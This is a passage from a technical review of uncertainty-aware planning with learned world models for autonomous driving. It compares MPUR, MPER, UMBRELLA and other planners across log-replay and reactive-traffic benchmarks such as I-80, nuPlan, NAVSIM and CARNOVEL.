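In the test, the policy controls one car, which starts at its recorded speed. The other cars repeat their recorded movements and do not react to it, a setup called log replay. Henaff and colleagues chose log replay because realistic reacting traffic would have required a human-like driving policy, which they were trying to build.

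They trained each policy three times from different random seeds. The table gives the averages and the spread between runs.

| Method | World model | Mean distance (m) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | none | 209.4 | 100.0 |
| No action (constant speed and direction) | none | 87.3 | 16.2 |
| One-step imitation | none | 73.8 ± 7.9 | 7.3 ± 4.1 |
| No penalty | stochastic | 17.1 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
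| No penalty | deterministic | 11.9 ± 4.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MPUR | stochastic, z-dropout | 171.2 ± 4.5 | 74.8 ± 3.0 |
| MPUR | stochastic | 166.8 ± 2.4 | 71.8 ± 1.0 |
| MPUR | deterministic | 162.4 ± 2.8 | 69.1 ± 1.6 |
| Expert matching (MPER) | stochastic | 70.0 ± 8.0 | 4.6 ± 2.1 |
| Expert matching (MPER) | deterministic | 157.4 ± 0.7 | 63.7 ± 0.5 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two deterministic policies, which differ only in the penalty. Removing it lowered success from 69.1% to zero. With about 560 test cars, the sampling error on a success rate near 70% is roughly four percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the drop. The differences among the three MPUR variants are too close to that margin to support firm conclusions.

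Without the penalty, the policy travelled only 12 to 17 metres on average, compared with 87 metres for a car that took no action. According to Canziani's notes, the policy had learned actions for which the world model predicted an entirely black image. Such an image has zero cost because it contains no cars to hit or lane markings to cross.

One-step imitation failed for a different reason. Henaff and colleagues trained that policy only to copy the recorded driver's next action, and it often veered across the lanes. Small errors take such a policy into positions that no recorded driver was in, and its training doesn't teach it how to recover.

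Other researchers have approximately reproduced the main result. In *UMBRELLA*, Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues (2021) measured a 70% success rate for MPUR in the same environment. Sobal and colleagues found a 25.2% crash rate in replay, which fell below 10% when the other cars could react. The public code repository, *pytorch-PPUU*, includes a trained policy that succeeds in 82.0% of episodes. However, its training script also tracks a cost for leaving the road, which the original objective lacked, so the improvement may not come from better use of uncertainty.

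### Longer rollouts

MPUR and expert matching both improved greatly as Henaff and colleagues lengthened the rollouts used in training. Longer rollouts give model errors more time to build up, but they also show the consequences of small mistakes. At 15 metres per second, a heading error of two degrees moves the car sideways by about five centimetres in one step, less than a tenth of a pixel. After two seconds the shift is about a metre, which can change both the driving cost and the penalty.

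Long rollouts also help expert matching, which uses no uncertainty estimate, so their benefit is not specific to the penalty. The results table reports each method at its best rollout length, which may make all the trained policies look slightly better than they would with a length fixed beforehand.

### How large the penalty had to be

Henaff and colleagues also measured the uncertainty behind the predicted driving costs of 0.05 without the penalty and 0.13 with it. It was 1081.2 for the unpenalized policy and 0.4 for the penalized one. Their combined costs are equal when

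$$0.05+1081.2\,\lambda=0.13+0.4\,\lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{0.08}{1080.8}\approx 0.000074$$

| $\lambda$ | Cost of unpenalized policy | Cost of penalized policy | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | Unpenalized |
| 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0.13 | Unpenalized |
| 0.000074 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Tie |
| 0.001 | 1.13 | 0.13 | Penalized |
| 0.5 | 540.65 | 0.33 | Penalized |

The driving cost alone ranks the policies in the wrong order. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.00007 corrects the ranking, and Henaff and colleagues used a value nearly 7,000 times larger.

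Training with $\lambda=0.0001$ might still not have produced a good driver. The calculation compares only two finished policies, while training searches among many others and might find a less conspicuous error. A policy with a predicted cost of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 10 would score better than the penalized policy at any $\lambda$ below about 0.008. At $\lambda=0.5$, a policy with the same predicted cost would need an uncertainty below 0.56 to score better, close to the penalized policy's 0.4. Henaff and colleagues report results only for $\lambda=0.5$, so it is unclear how much smaller the weight could have been, or whether a larger one would have made the car too cautious.

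If the 0.4 is in the normalized units described above, it is about what ordinary recorded driving would produce, since a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 averages 0.40 when its negative values are replaced with zero. In that case, the penalty had brought the uncertainty of the policy's predicted states back to a normal level. The policy still failed in 26.5% of episodes. Some of those failures may be due to neighbouring vehicles that could not make room, and others to the driving cost, on which Diehl and colleagues found that MPUR scored better than the human drivers. Henaff and colleagues do not report how far the car strayed from familiar states during the test.

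### Uncertainty or closeness to the data

The penalty made the difference between failure and moderate success, but that doesn't prove that uncertainty was the essential ingredient. Any term that kept the policy near the recordings might have worked. Henaff and colleagues tested one such alternative, which they call MPER, for model-predictive policy with expert regularization. It rolls out the policy in the same world model but asks the predicted states to match those that the recorded driver went through:

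$$\min_\psi\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|\hat s_{t+i}-s_{t+i}\|_2$$

With the deterministic model, this reached 63.7% without any estimate of uncertainty. MPUR reached 69.1% with the same kind of model, a difference of 5.4 points. Even that difference may not be due to uncertainty, because MPUR also minimizes the driving cost, which the formula for MPER leaves out. (Canziani's notes describe a version that includes it.)

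MPER and one-step imitation both learn from the recorded drivers, yet MPER succeeded about nine times as often. The main difference is that MPER compares whole rollouts, so the policy has to correct its small errors before they grow. Rollouts alone were not enough, since the unpenalized policies also trained on them and never succeeded. MPUR and deterministic MPER both pull the policy towards the data over many steps, and this seems to account for most of the improvement.

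MPER succeeded in only 4.6% of episodes with the stochastic model. To match one recorded future, it takes its latent variables from the encoder, and these can already contain the turn that the policy is supposed to learn. MPER also needs recordings of drivers worth copying, whereas MPUR can use any recordings that teach the model how traffic moves. MPUR may also depart from what a particular driver did, as long as the model's uncertainty stays low. Log replay is a poor test of this advantage because, as Diehl and colleagues point out, the surest way to succeed among cars that don't react is to drive exactly like the recorded human.

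Results from Sobal and colleagues further weaken the case for the penalty. Their planner optimized its actions through a similar traffic model without an uncertainty cost and crashed in 25.4% of replayed episodes, about as often as MPUR. But it used exact equations for its own car's motion and an additional cost for leaving the road. It took only 11 optimization steps before each action, so it had less opportunity to find the model's errors than a policy trained over tens of thousands of updates.

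More recent work suggests that staying close to the data is not always enough either. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners on published world models for simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks. In one task, a point had to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The predicted end states of the failed plans looked ordinary, and their distance from the nearest training example distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success to 52% in this task but lowered it slightly in two others.

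The black images in the highway experiment were much easier to detect, so almost any measure of familiarity might have worked there. Tian and colleagues used a consistency check for the subtler errors. A small network infers the actions that would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. This raised success in the door task from 39% to 76% without an ensemble or dropout sampling.

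Other remedies change the optimization or the data. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes a planner that blocks gradients through the world model's state inputs, where small changes can exploit the model's errors, but keeps gradients through the actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes retraining the model on corrected versions of the planner's trajectories. That requires knowing where the planner's actions really lead, which a fixed set of highway recordings can't show.

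## Replayed traffic against traffic that reacts

MPUR's failure rate of roughly one in four was measured in log replay, where other cars couldn't brake or steer to avoid a collision. Henaff and colleagues expected this to make the test harder than real traffic. But replay can also make a test easier, and a single failure rate doesn't show which effect was stronger.

### How replay misjudges a driver

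Replayed traffic looks plausible if the tested car drives much like the human it replaces, but the other cars' movements make less sense the further the tested car departs from that human's path.

Suppose that in the recording, a van follows the human driver at a distance of 10 metres. The tested car drives one metre per second slower than the human did, to leave more room in front. After ten seconds, the replayed van hits it from behind, whereas a real driver would have slowed down. Sideways movement is also risky, and Sobal and colleagues point out that replayed cars can squeeze a car in a traffic jam if it takes a different path from the recorded one. An uncertainty penalty that makes a car more cautious than the human could therefore raise its collision rate in replay, even if the caution would be safe on a road.

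Replay can also make a planner look safer than it is. Suppose that in the recording the human driver indicated and waited, and a lorry driver in the next lane slowed down to let the car in. In replay the gap opens at the same moment, even if the tested car swerves into it without warning. If the car cuts in elsewhere with half a metre to spare, the test records no collision, though a real lorry driver might have braked hard and caused a crash further back.

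### The I-80 test with reacting cars

Sobal and colleagues repeated the highway test in reactive traffic, with a learned policy in control of every other car. They compared four methods:

- The original policy is MPUR.
- The exact-motion policy computes its own car's movement with standard equations, so the network only has to predict the surroundings. Its cost also includes a term for leaving the road.
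- The exact-motion planner has the same world model but searches for actions at every step instead of training a policy in advance.
- The separate-forecast planner predicts the traffic as if its own car kept its speed and direction, then searches for the best actions within that fixed forecast.

The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in failure.

| Method | Uncertainty penalty | Log replay | Exact-motion policy drives the others | Original policy drives the others |
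|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | yes | 25.2 ± 3.0 | 9.5 ± 1.0 | 5.7 ± 2.6 |
| Exact-motion policy | apparently yes | 15.1 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
| Exact-motion planner | no | 25.4 ± 1.4 | 4.2 ± 1.1 | 3.3 ± 0.9 |
| Separate-forecast planner | none listed | 13.2 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.6 |

Every method failed far less often in reactive traffic than in replay. Unfair collisions in replay probably explain much of the difference, but they may not explain all of it. Cars that react can also get out of the way of a bad driver, and the failure rate doesn't measure how often they had to.

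An improvement can also fail to show up in replay. In an appendix, Sobal and colleagues added the off-road cost to the original policy. Its failure rate hardly changed in replay (25.2% to 25.4%), but fell from 7.3% to 2.1% among cars driven by the exact-motion policy. (The appendix's starting figures differ slightly from those in the main comparison.) A gain of a few points is easy to miss when collisions with unresponsive cars make up much of the failure rate.

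Only some of the methods kept the uncertainty penalty. The original policy uses Henaff and colleagues' cost function unchanged. The exact-motion policy uses the same function plus the off-road term, which implies that it kept the penalty, although the paper doesn't say so outright. The exact-motion planner left the penalty out, and the published cost of the separate-forecast planner contains no uncertainty term.

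The comparison therefore can't isolate the penalty's effect. The exact-motion policy failed less often than the exact-motion planner in every test, and Sobal and colleagues conclude that training a policy works better than planning at every step. But the planner also lacked the penalty, which could instead explain why it failed more often.

The separate-forecast planner had the lowest failure rate in replay, apparently without a penalty. It may have had less need for one because its actions never enter the learned network, so it can't search for actions that make the network predict an empty road. The drawback is that its forecast assumes other vehicles don't react to the car. This is true of replayed traffic but not of real traffic, so replay may favour this method, as Sobal and colleagues acknowledge. In reactive traffic, the exact-motion policy did slightly better.

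### Reacting cars from the same family

The policies that drove the other cars came from the same family as the tested methods and were trained on the same 45 minutes of recordings. The tested methods and the other cars may therefore drive in similar ways that make them easy for one another to handle. The original policy failed less often among copies of itself (5.7%) than among exact-motion policies (9.5%), although its results varied too much between training runs to be sure of the difference. The exact-motion policy did equally well among both.

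In a stress test, Sobal and colleagues placed each method between two cars and made the car in front brake suddenly. Only the separate-forecast planner reacted in time. The exact-motion policy failed, despite its 1% failure rate in reactive traffic. One possible explanation in the paper is that trained policies tend to produce smooth actions rather than extreme ones. If so, traffic driven by such policies would rarely brake hard either, and the reactive test would contain few emergencies. However, the stress test used a single hand-designed scene.

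Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, studied the problem with eight kinds of traffic. They trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive every car in the scene, and tested it on 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction. Their score runs from 0 to 100, with zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. The policy scored 59 among cars driven by self-play, 45 among rule-based cars and 37 in log replay. Self-play traffic was easier for other planners too, which explains part of this gap, but a rule-based planner gained only 5 points when self-play cars replaced the rule-based ones, compared with 14 for the self-play policy.

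The same experiment shows that replay favours imitation. A planner trained to copy human drivers scored 38 in replay, about the same as the self-play policy. In the seven kinds of reacting traffic, it scored 10 to 30 points lower than the self-play policy.

### Tracking errors in the I-80 recordings

Replay and learned traffic models both depend on accurate recordings, but researchers have reported errors in the standard data for studying how drivers follow one another. These data, which include the I-80 recordings, come from the Federal Highway Administration's Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM). The agency presented them as the most detailed and accurate of their kind. *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) notes that a growing minority of researchers had found unrealistic relationships in the data. *The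 highD Dataset* (2018) reports false collisions and physically implausible speeds and accelerations in the raw NGSIM trajectories.

Comparisons with the original video show how some of these errors arose. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) describes tracked positions that drifted away from the cars and a vehicle that received another vehicle's identity number after changing lanes. It also reports errors at almost every shockwave (a wave of braking that travels backwards through dense traffic), when a planner most needs to know how the car ahead is moving.

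Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, traced other errors to the joins between the seven cameras. The NGSIM team had assumed that each camera's view began exactly where the previous one ended, but almost all neighbouring views overlapped slightly. If an overlap measures half a metre, a car appears to jump forward by that distance as it passes from one camera to the next. Over a tenth of a second, the jump adds a false 5 metres per second to the car's speed, and smoothing only spreads the error over more time steps. When Coifman and Li tracked the vehicles again by hand and corrected the alignment, they obtained 23% more vehicles and followed them over a 14% longer distance. If some of the missing vehicles were in the middle of the traffic, replay shows free space where there was a car.

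Speed errors also affect MPUR's training, because Henaff and colleagues calculated the drivers' actions from changes in recorded speed. A false jump in speed becomes a burst of acceleration followed by braking. An uncertainty penalty is unlikely to correct this, because thousands of cars pass the same joins between camera views, and the model can learn the error with little disagreement among its predictions. Neither Henaff and colleagues nor Sobal and colleagues measured how much these errors changed their results.

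### Reactivity in newer benchmarks

Newer benchmarks use larger recordings and, increasingly, several kinds of traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, present nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of driving from four cities and can run the same scene with replayed or reacting cars. Its collision score counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault, which should excuse many of the rear-end hits that replay causes. The reacting cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for acceleration:

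$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\big(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\big)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, $s^*$ the desired gap and $a$ the maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$ controls how acceleration fades as the car approaches its desired speed. For example, a van travelling at 10 metres per second, with $v_0=15$, $s^*=15$, $a=1.5$ and $\delta=4$, accelerates at 0.8 metres per second squared when the car ahead is 30 metres away. If the tested car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the van brakes at 2.2 metres per second squared, while a replayed van would drive on. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

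The choice of traffic made little difference to the scores of nuPlan's baseline planners. The learned planner UrbanDriver scored 0.68 out of 1 in replayed traffic and 0.67 among IDM cars. A planner that uses the IDM rose from 0.73 to 0.76, but Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this planner may have an unfair advantage in traffic that follows similar rules. These differences are much smaller than those on I-80, perhaps because nuPlan ignores collisions that the tested car didn't cause and includes progress and comfort in its score.

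IDM cars also react in a limited way. They follow the middle of their lane and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead, so they don't steer aside for a car edging in. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a model trained on human driving. The table shows scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes.

| Tested driver | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |
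| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| IDM planner (rule-based) | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |

PDM-Closed leads the planners in IDM traffic but falls behind both learned planners when the other cars drive more like humans. The low score for the recorded human drive suggests that IDM traffic is unrealistic, since the same drive took place on a real road. The learned traffic is biased toward the original scene, because only the cars that interact most with the tested car use the learned model and the rest replay their recordings. This may favour planners that imitate the human.

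*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hagedorn and colleagues that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are. The paper adds that parts of the nuPlan score compare the car's path with the human's, so a planner loses points for taking a different path even if it drives well. Some newer papers report results for several kinds of traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, tests planners among replayed cars, IDM cars and cars driven by a learned model.

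### How well cheap tests agree with full ones

A full nuPlan simulation runs the planner ten times per simulated second. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test that needs less computation, in which the planner sees a recorded scene once and commits to a path for a few seconds while the other cars follow their recorded paths. The test's score agrees better with full simulation than older scores based on distance from the human driver's path. That agreement changed little when the full simulation replaced the replayed cars with ones that react according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) doesn't count the test as closed-loop, because the planner's actions don't affect what it sees next.

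*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared NAVSIM results with those from Bench2Drive, where a planner drives whole routes among simulated cars that react. The two benchmarks' rankings of eight planners had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. With so few planners, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. NAVSIM's collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive results, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. Its score for progress along the route was a better predictor, at 0.83.

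SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, ranked third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving and running out of time. If they are right, replay-based scores could make an overcautious planner look better than it is. But their explanation is doubtful, because the scoring rules used for these results report slow driving separately and relax the time limit.

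Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to NAVSIM. Before the test, they generate camera images from positions around the place that the human reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The planner first plans from the recorded scene, among IDM cars, and then plans again from each generated position. The combined score is

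$$s=s_1\sum_i \hat w_i\,s_{2,i}$$

where $s_1$ is the score for the first path and $s_{2,i}$ the score from position $i$. The weight $\hat w_i$ is largest for positions close to where the first path ended. If the first path scores 0.9 and the weighted average of the later scores is 0.8, the result is 0.72.

Across 83 planners, this score accounted for about 80% of the variation in full nuPlan scores, compared with about 70% for a single-stage score. It averaged 13 planner runs per scene instead of 80. But the planners were variants of only five designs and ranged from simple constant-motion rules to strong planners, which makes high agreement easier. The full simulation also used nuPlan's reactive traffic, and Peng and colleagues showed that rankings can change when a learned model replaces it. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on real roads.

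The second stage can also show how a planner handles small departures from its training distribution. One camera-based planner scored 61.0 on generated images from the recorded starting positions and 44.2 on those from the second-stage positions. Its accuracy at recognizing roads and vehicles fell only from 37.6 to 36.9 on a 100-point scale, so the drop in its planning score was probably due mostly to the unfamiliar positions rather than poorer images.

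## Driving simulators with unfamiliar scenes

The generated positions in that test stay close to a human's path. A car can also meet something that its training data lacks, such as a roundabout. Researchers can create such encounters safely in a simulator by training a planner in one setting and testing it in another. Filos and colleagues did this in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. On roundabouts, their ensemble with worst-case planning succeeded in 42% of runs, while a single network succeeded in 20%.

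### Scoring plans by what an expert would do

Filos and colleagues call their method robust imitative planning. Each network in the ensemble learns from recordings how likely an expert driver would be to follow a path $y$ in a scene $x$. It builds up this likelihood one position at a time:

$$q_k(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\big(s_t;\ \mu_k(s_{<t},x),\ \Sigma_k(s_{<t},x)\big)$$

Network $k$ uses the scene and the path so far to predict a Gaussian distribution for each position $s_t$, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. A path scores well if it stays close to the predicted means. The planner adds a term that rewards ending near the goal, then adjusts the path in small steps to raise the total score.

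These networks model the driver, not the traffic, so the planner can't exploit a false traffic prediction, such as the empty road that the unpenalized highway policy relied on. It can still find a path that a network wrongly scores as typical of an expert, and the ensemble is meant to catch this kind of error.

Besides the worst-case rule, Filos and colleagues tested an average rule, which adds up the logarithms of the members' likelihoods. This rule is more cautious than an ordinary average of the likelihoods. Suppose a car trained only on ordinary junctions reaches a roundabout. Its three member networks assign likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 to driving straight across the island, and all three assign 0.3 to driving around it. The ordinary average favours driving straight across, by 0.6 to 0.3. The table shows the scores with logarithms.

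| Rule | Straight across | Around | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | −0.11 | −1.20 | Straight across |
| Average | −2.37 | −1.20 | Around |
| Worst case | −6.91 | −1.20 | Around |

Under the average rule, a likelihood near zero from one network is enough to rule out a plan, because the logarithm of a number near zero is very low. A moderately low likelihood is not enough. For example, if the third network gave driving straight across a likelihood of 0.2, the planner would choose that plan under the average rule but still reject it under the worst-case rule.

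### Results on CARNOVEL

The planners learned from expert driving by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. Filos and colleagues then tested them on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks they built from scenes missing from that town, including roundabouts, hills and turns that aren't right-angled. The table shows success rates, meaning the percentage of runs in which the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation. The best-case rule uses the same kind of ensemble but relies on its most favourable member.

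| Scenes | Single network | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns (7 routes) | 74.3 ± 11.3 | 68.6 ± 9.0 | 84.3 ± 14.2 | 87.1 ± 14.2 |
| Busy town (11 routes) | 47.1 ± 14.5 | 50.9 ± 20.6 | 64.5 ± 23.3 | 62.7 ± 5.2 |
| Hills (4 routes) | 70.0 ± 10.5 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 97.5 ± 7.9 | 87.5 ± 13.2 |
| Roundabouts (5 routes) | 20.0 ± 9.4 | 6.0 ± 9.7 | 38.0 ± 6.3 | 42.0 ± 6.3 |

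Many of the error bars overlap. The paper labels them standard errors, but they match the standard deviation across ten rounds in which the car drove each route once. On the roundabouts, 42.0 ± 6.3 is possible only if the worst-case planner completed two of the five routes in nine rounds and three in the other. The single network completed one route in eight of its ten rounds. The random changes between rounds thus made little difference, and each planner probably completed mostly the same routes in every round. If so, the rise from 20% to 42% reflects about one more completed route out of five.

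Testing more roundabouts might settle the matter, but repeating the same five routes would not. The evidence across all 27 routes is stronger. The average and worst-case rules beat the single network in all four kinds of scene, with overall success rates of about 70% and 69%, compared with 53%.

The best-case rule succeeded about 51% of the time overall, no better than the single network, so training several networks didn't help by itself. The gain came from treating disagreement among the networks as a reason to avoid a plan. The average rule did better than the most pessimistic rule on the hills and in the busy town, so the results don't show that the most pessimistic rule is best.

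Filos and colleagues also tried a planner that chose from a fixed library of 64 typical paths. It ran about 20 times faster and did just as well in familiar scenes, but it was not useful in unfamiliar ones. The library may have no path that fits a roundabout, for example.

A new town with familiar kinds of road seems to be a much easier test than a new road layout. Filos and colleagues report that the single-network method succeeds almost every time in CARLA's standard challenge, even in a second town where it hasn't trained. On the roundabouts, its success rate is 20%.

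On recorded drives from the nuScenes data set, the worst-case rule also improved predictions of human driving. In Boston, the average distance between the planned and actual paths fell from 3.64 metres with a single network to 3.29 metres with the worst-case rule. Filos and colleagues could not choose which scenes went into the training set, so this result doesn't show how the method handles unfamiliar scenes. The planner never controlled a car in this test.

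### Four seconds before a crash

An uncertainty estimate could also warn a human driver to take over. To test this, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before impact. The variance of the ensemble's scores,

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big],$$

was a useful warning sign. For the single network, they used the negative logarithm of its own likelihood, which didn't detect the coming crashes.

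But every CARNOVEL task is unfamiliar by design, so a high value four seconds before a crash may mean only that the whole roundabout is unfamiliar, not that the car is about to make a mistake. That would still be enough to trigger a handover to a human, as long as the human had time to react.

An adaptive version of the planner hands control to an expert when the variance passes a threshold, and the networks learn from what the expert does. CARLA's autopilot served as the expert in the tests, and success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues set the threshold to limit missed dangers, but this doesn't limit false alarms. They also warn that the networks can forget what they learned earlier as they train on new demonstrations, and may need many of them.

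### Worst-case planning at a busy junction

UMBRELLA, a planner by Diehl and colleagues, predicts the traffic with the same type of stochastic world model as the MPUR highway policy, but it plans while driving. A network that imitates the recorded drivers proposes actions, and the planner adds noise to them and rolls them out in the world model. It then averages the actions, weighting those from rollout $n$ in proportion to $e^{\kappa R_n}$, where $R_n$ is the rollout's predicted reward. At $\kappa=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a rollout with a reward of 6 gets about seven times the weight of one with a reward of 2.

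The worst-case version, UMBRELLA-P, adds up the rewards of all the rollouts from each ensemble member and keeps only the rollouts of the member with the lowest total. Scoring each plan by the member that predicts the lowest reward for it can lead to a different choice. Suppose one member predicts a reward of 8 for turning now and 1 for waiting, while the other predicts 3 and 5. UMBRELLA-P keeps the second member's rollouts, because their total is 8 rather than 9, and leans towards waiting. If each plan were scored by its lowest predicted reward, turning would get 3 and waiting 1, so the car would turn.

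Diehl and colleagues used just two ensemble members, so the worst case is the lower of two totals. Each member also has its own imitation network to propose actions, so a low total may reflect poor proposals rather than a pessimistic prediction of the traffic.

In the main test, a car had to turn left across traffic at a busy CARLA junction without a traffic light to protect it. The training data came from 1,200 collision-free episodes. A scripted driver produced 400 of them, the same driver with random disturbances produced another 400, and a human using a keyboard produced the rest. The script was written as if the car always had right of way, so the recordings still contained risky driving. Diehl and colleagues ran 30 scenarios in a familiar setting, where the car started from the same places as in training, and 30 in a shifted setting, where they changed the starting arrangement to create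 new situations.

| Planner | Success, familiar | Success, shifted | Time to cross, familiar (s) | Time to cross, shifted (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELLA | 0.63 | 0.43 | 11.62 | 13.10 |
| UMBRELLA-P (worst case) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 11.97 | 13.55 |
| MBOP (single-future world model) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 11.78 | 13.37 |

Worst-case planning did worse in the familiar setting and better in the shifted one. According to Diehl and colleagues, UMBRELLA-P plans for the model in which other drivers refuse to give way. The car then waits for a clearer gap, so each successful turn takes a little longer. This should help when the more optimistic model is wrong, but it should also make the car miss chances to turn when that model is right.

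UMBRELLA succeeded in more scenarios than UMBRELLA-P in the familiar setting (19 against 15) but fewer in the shifted one (13 against 16). This pattern is plausible but rests on very few episodes. With 15 successes in 30, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Modelling several possible futures had a larger effect. MBOP, which differs from UMBRELLA in predicting a single future, succeeded in only 8 familiar and 6 shifted scenarios.

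Diehl and colleagues also tuned the planner's settings during the evaluation, which can favor settings that did well by chance. On the highway task below, UMBRELLA succeeded in 60% of episodes with two ensemble members but only 43% with one or four. There is no obvious reason why four should be worse than two, so some of this difference is probably noise.

### The cost of caution in familiar scenes

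The highway task is the log-replay test on Interstate 80, where the test scenes closely resemble the training data. The human rows in the table give the values for the recorded drives.

| Driver | Success rate | Proximity reward | Lane reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 1.00 | 0.821 | 0.642 | 1.463 |
| MPUR | 0.70 | 0.886 | 0.896 | 1.781 |
| UMBRELLA | 0.60 | 0.817 | 0.902 | 1.718 |
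| UMBRELLA-P (worst case) | 0.53 | 0.820 | 0.904 | 1.724 |
| MBOP | 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 1.669 |

UMBRELLA-P changed lanes less often and became trapped more often than UMBRELLA. It usually stayed in its lane to avoid the risk of changing lanes, and the replayed car behind then ran into it, so this test probably overstates the harm of caution. The difference in success rate is also small. All the success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests this test had 30 episodes too. In that case, UMBRELLA-P failed only two more times than UMBRELLA.

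Every planner in the table earned more reward than the human but also crashed more often. UMBRELLA's total reward was 0.255 higher than the human's, and its lane reward, which was 0.260 higher, accounts for all of that lead. UMBRELLA stayed farther from the lane markings than the human did, but no farther from other cars. Drivers have to cross lane markings to change lanes, so the reward favours a car that stays in its lane even when it should move over.

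An uncertainty penalty can't fix this flaw in the reward. UMBRELLA-P crashed more than UMBRELLA but earned slightly more reward. Diehl and colleagues conclude that raising this reward does not necessarily improve driving.

### Braking when the plans disagree

Too much caution led to lost time in a larger CARLA experiment. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) tested the same planner, EnDfuser, with and without a cautious rule. EnDfuser uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible output in several steps. Here the output is a path for the next two seconds, based on camera images and laser scans. The network produces 128 candidate paths at once, each from a different sample of noise, and the car follows one of them.

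The program computes a desired speed from each of the 128 paths, and the car brakes if the variance of these speeds exceeds a threshold. All the paths come from one network, despite the paper's term "ensemble diffusion". The variance can be high because the network lacks data or because stopping and driving on are both reasonable, and Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish between the two. Like robust imitative planning, EnDfuser imitates a driver and doesn't predict how the traffic will respond.

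Wintel and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of routes. The LAV routes run through two towns left out of training, while the Longest6 routes run through the training towns, in denser traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and red-light violations.

| Routes and rule | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
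| LAV (new towns), no rule | 76.4 ± 5 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV, brake above 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Longest6 (training towns), no rule | 62.6 ± 6 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6, brake above 0.4 | 61.9 ± 6 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

With the rule, the car had fewer collisions and more timeouts on both sets. The driving score rose by 1.7 points in the new towns but fell by 0.7 in the training towns because the car completed less of its routes. This resembles the UMBRELLA result, but the cause may be traffic density rather than familiarity, since a car that brakes more often will lose more time where traffic is already slow.

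The differences are small compared with the noise. Each score is an average over 27 evaluations. If the evaluations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in the new towns would run from about −0.7 to 4.1 points. But the evaluations used only three trained networks, so the uncertainty about how a newly trained network would perform is probably larger.

Any rule that makes a car brake also makes it slower, and slower cars may crash less for that reason alone. Wintel and colleagues therefore tested cars that lacked the rule but always drove 0.5 or 1 kilometre per hour slower. The larger reduction raised the score about as much as the rule did, but caused more timeouts. This is some evidence that the rule makes the car brake at useful moments, though the scores were too similar to show how much better it is than driving slowly.

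It is also unclear how often the rule applied. Wintel and colleagues report a variance above 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of roughly 700,000 frames on Longest6. That is at most seven frames in 36 routes, too few to explain a lower collision rate. If the figure is a misprint for a fraction of 0.001, the number would be about 700 frames, which is more plausible.

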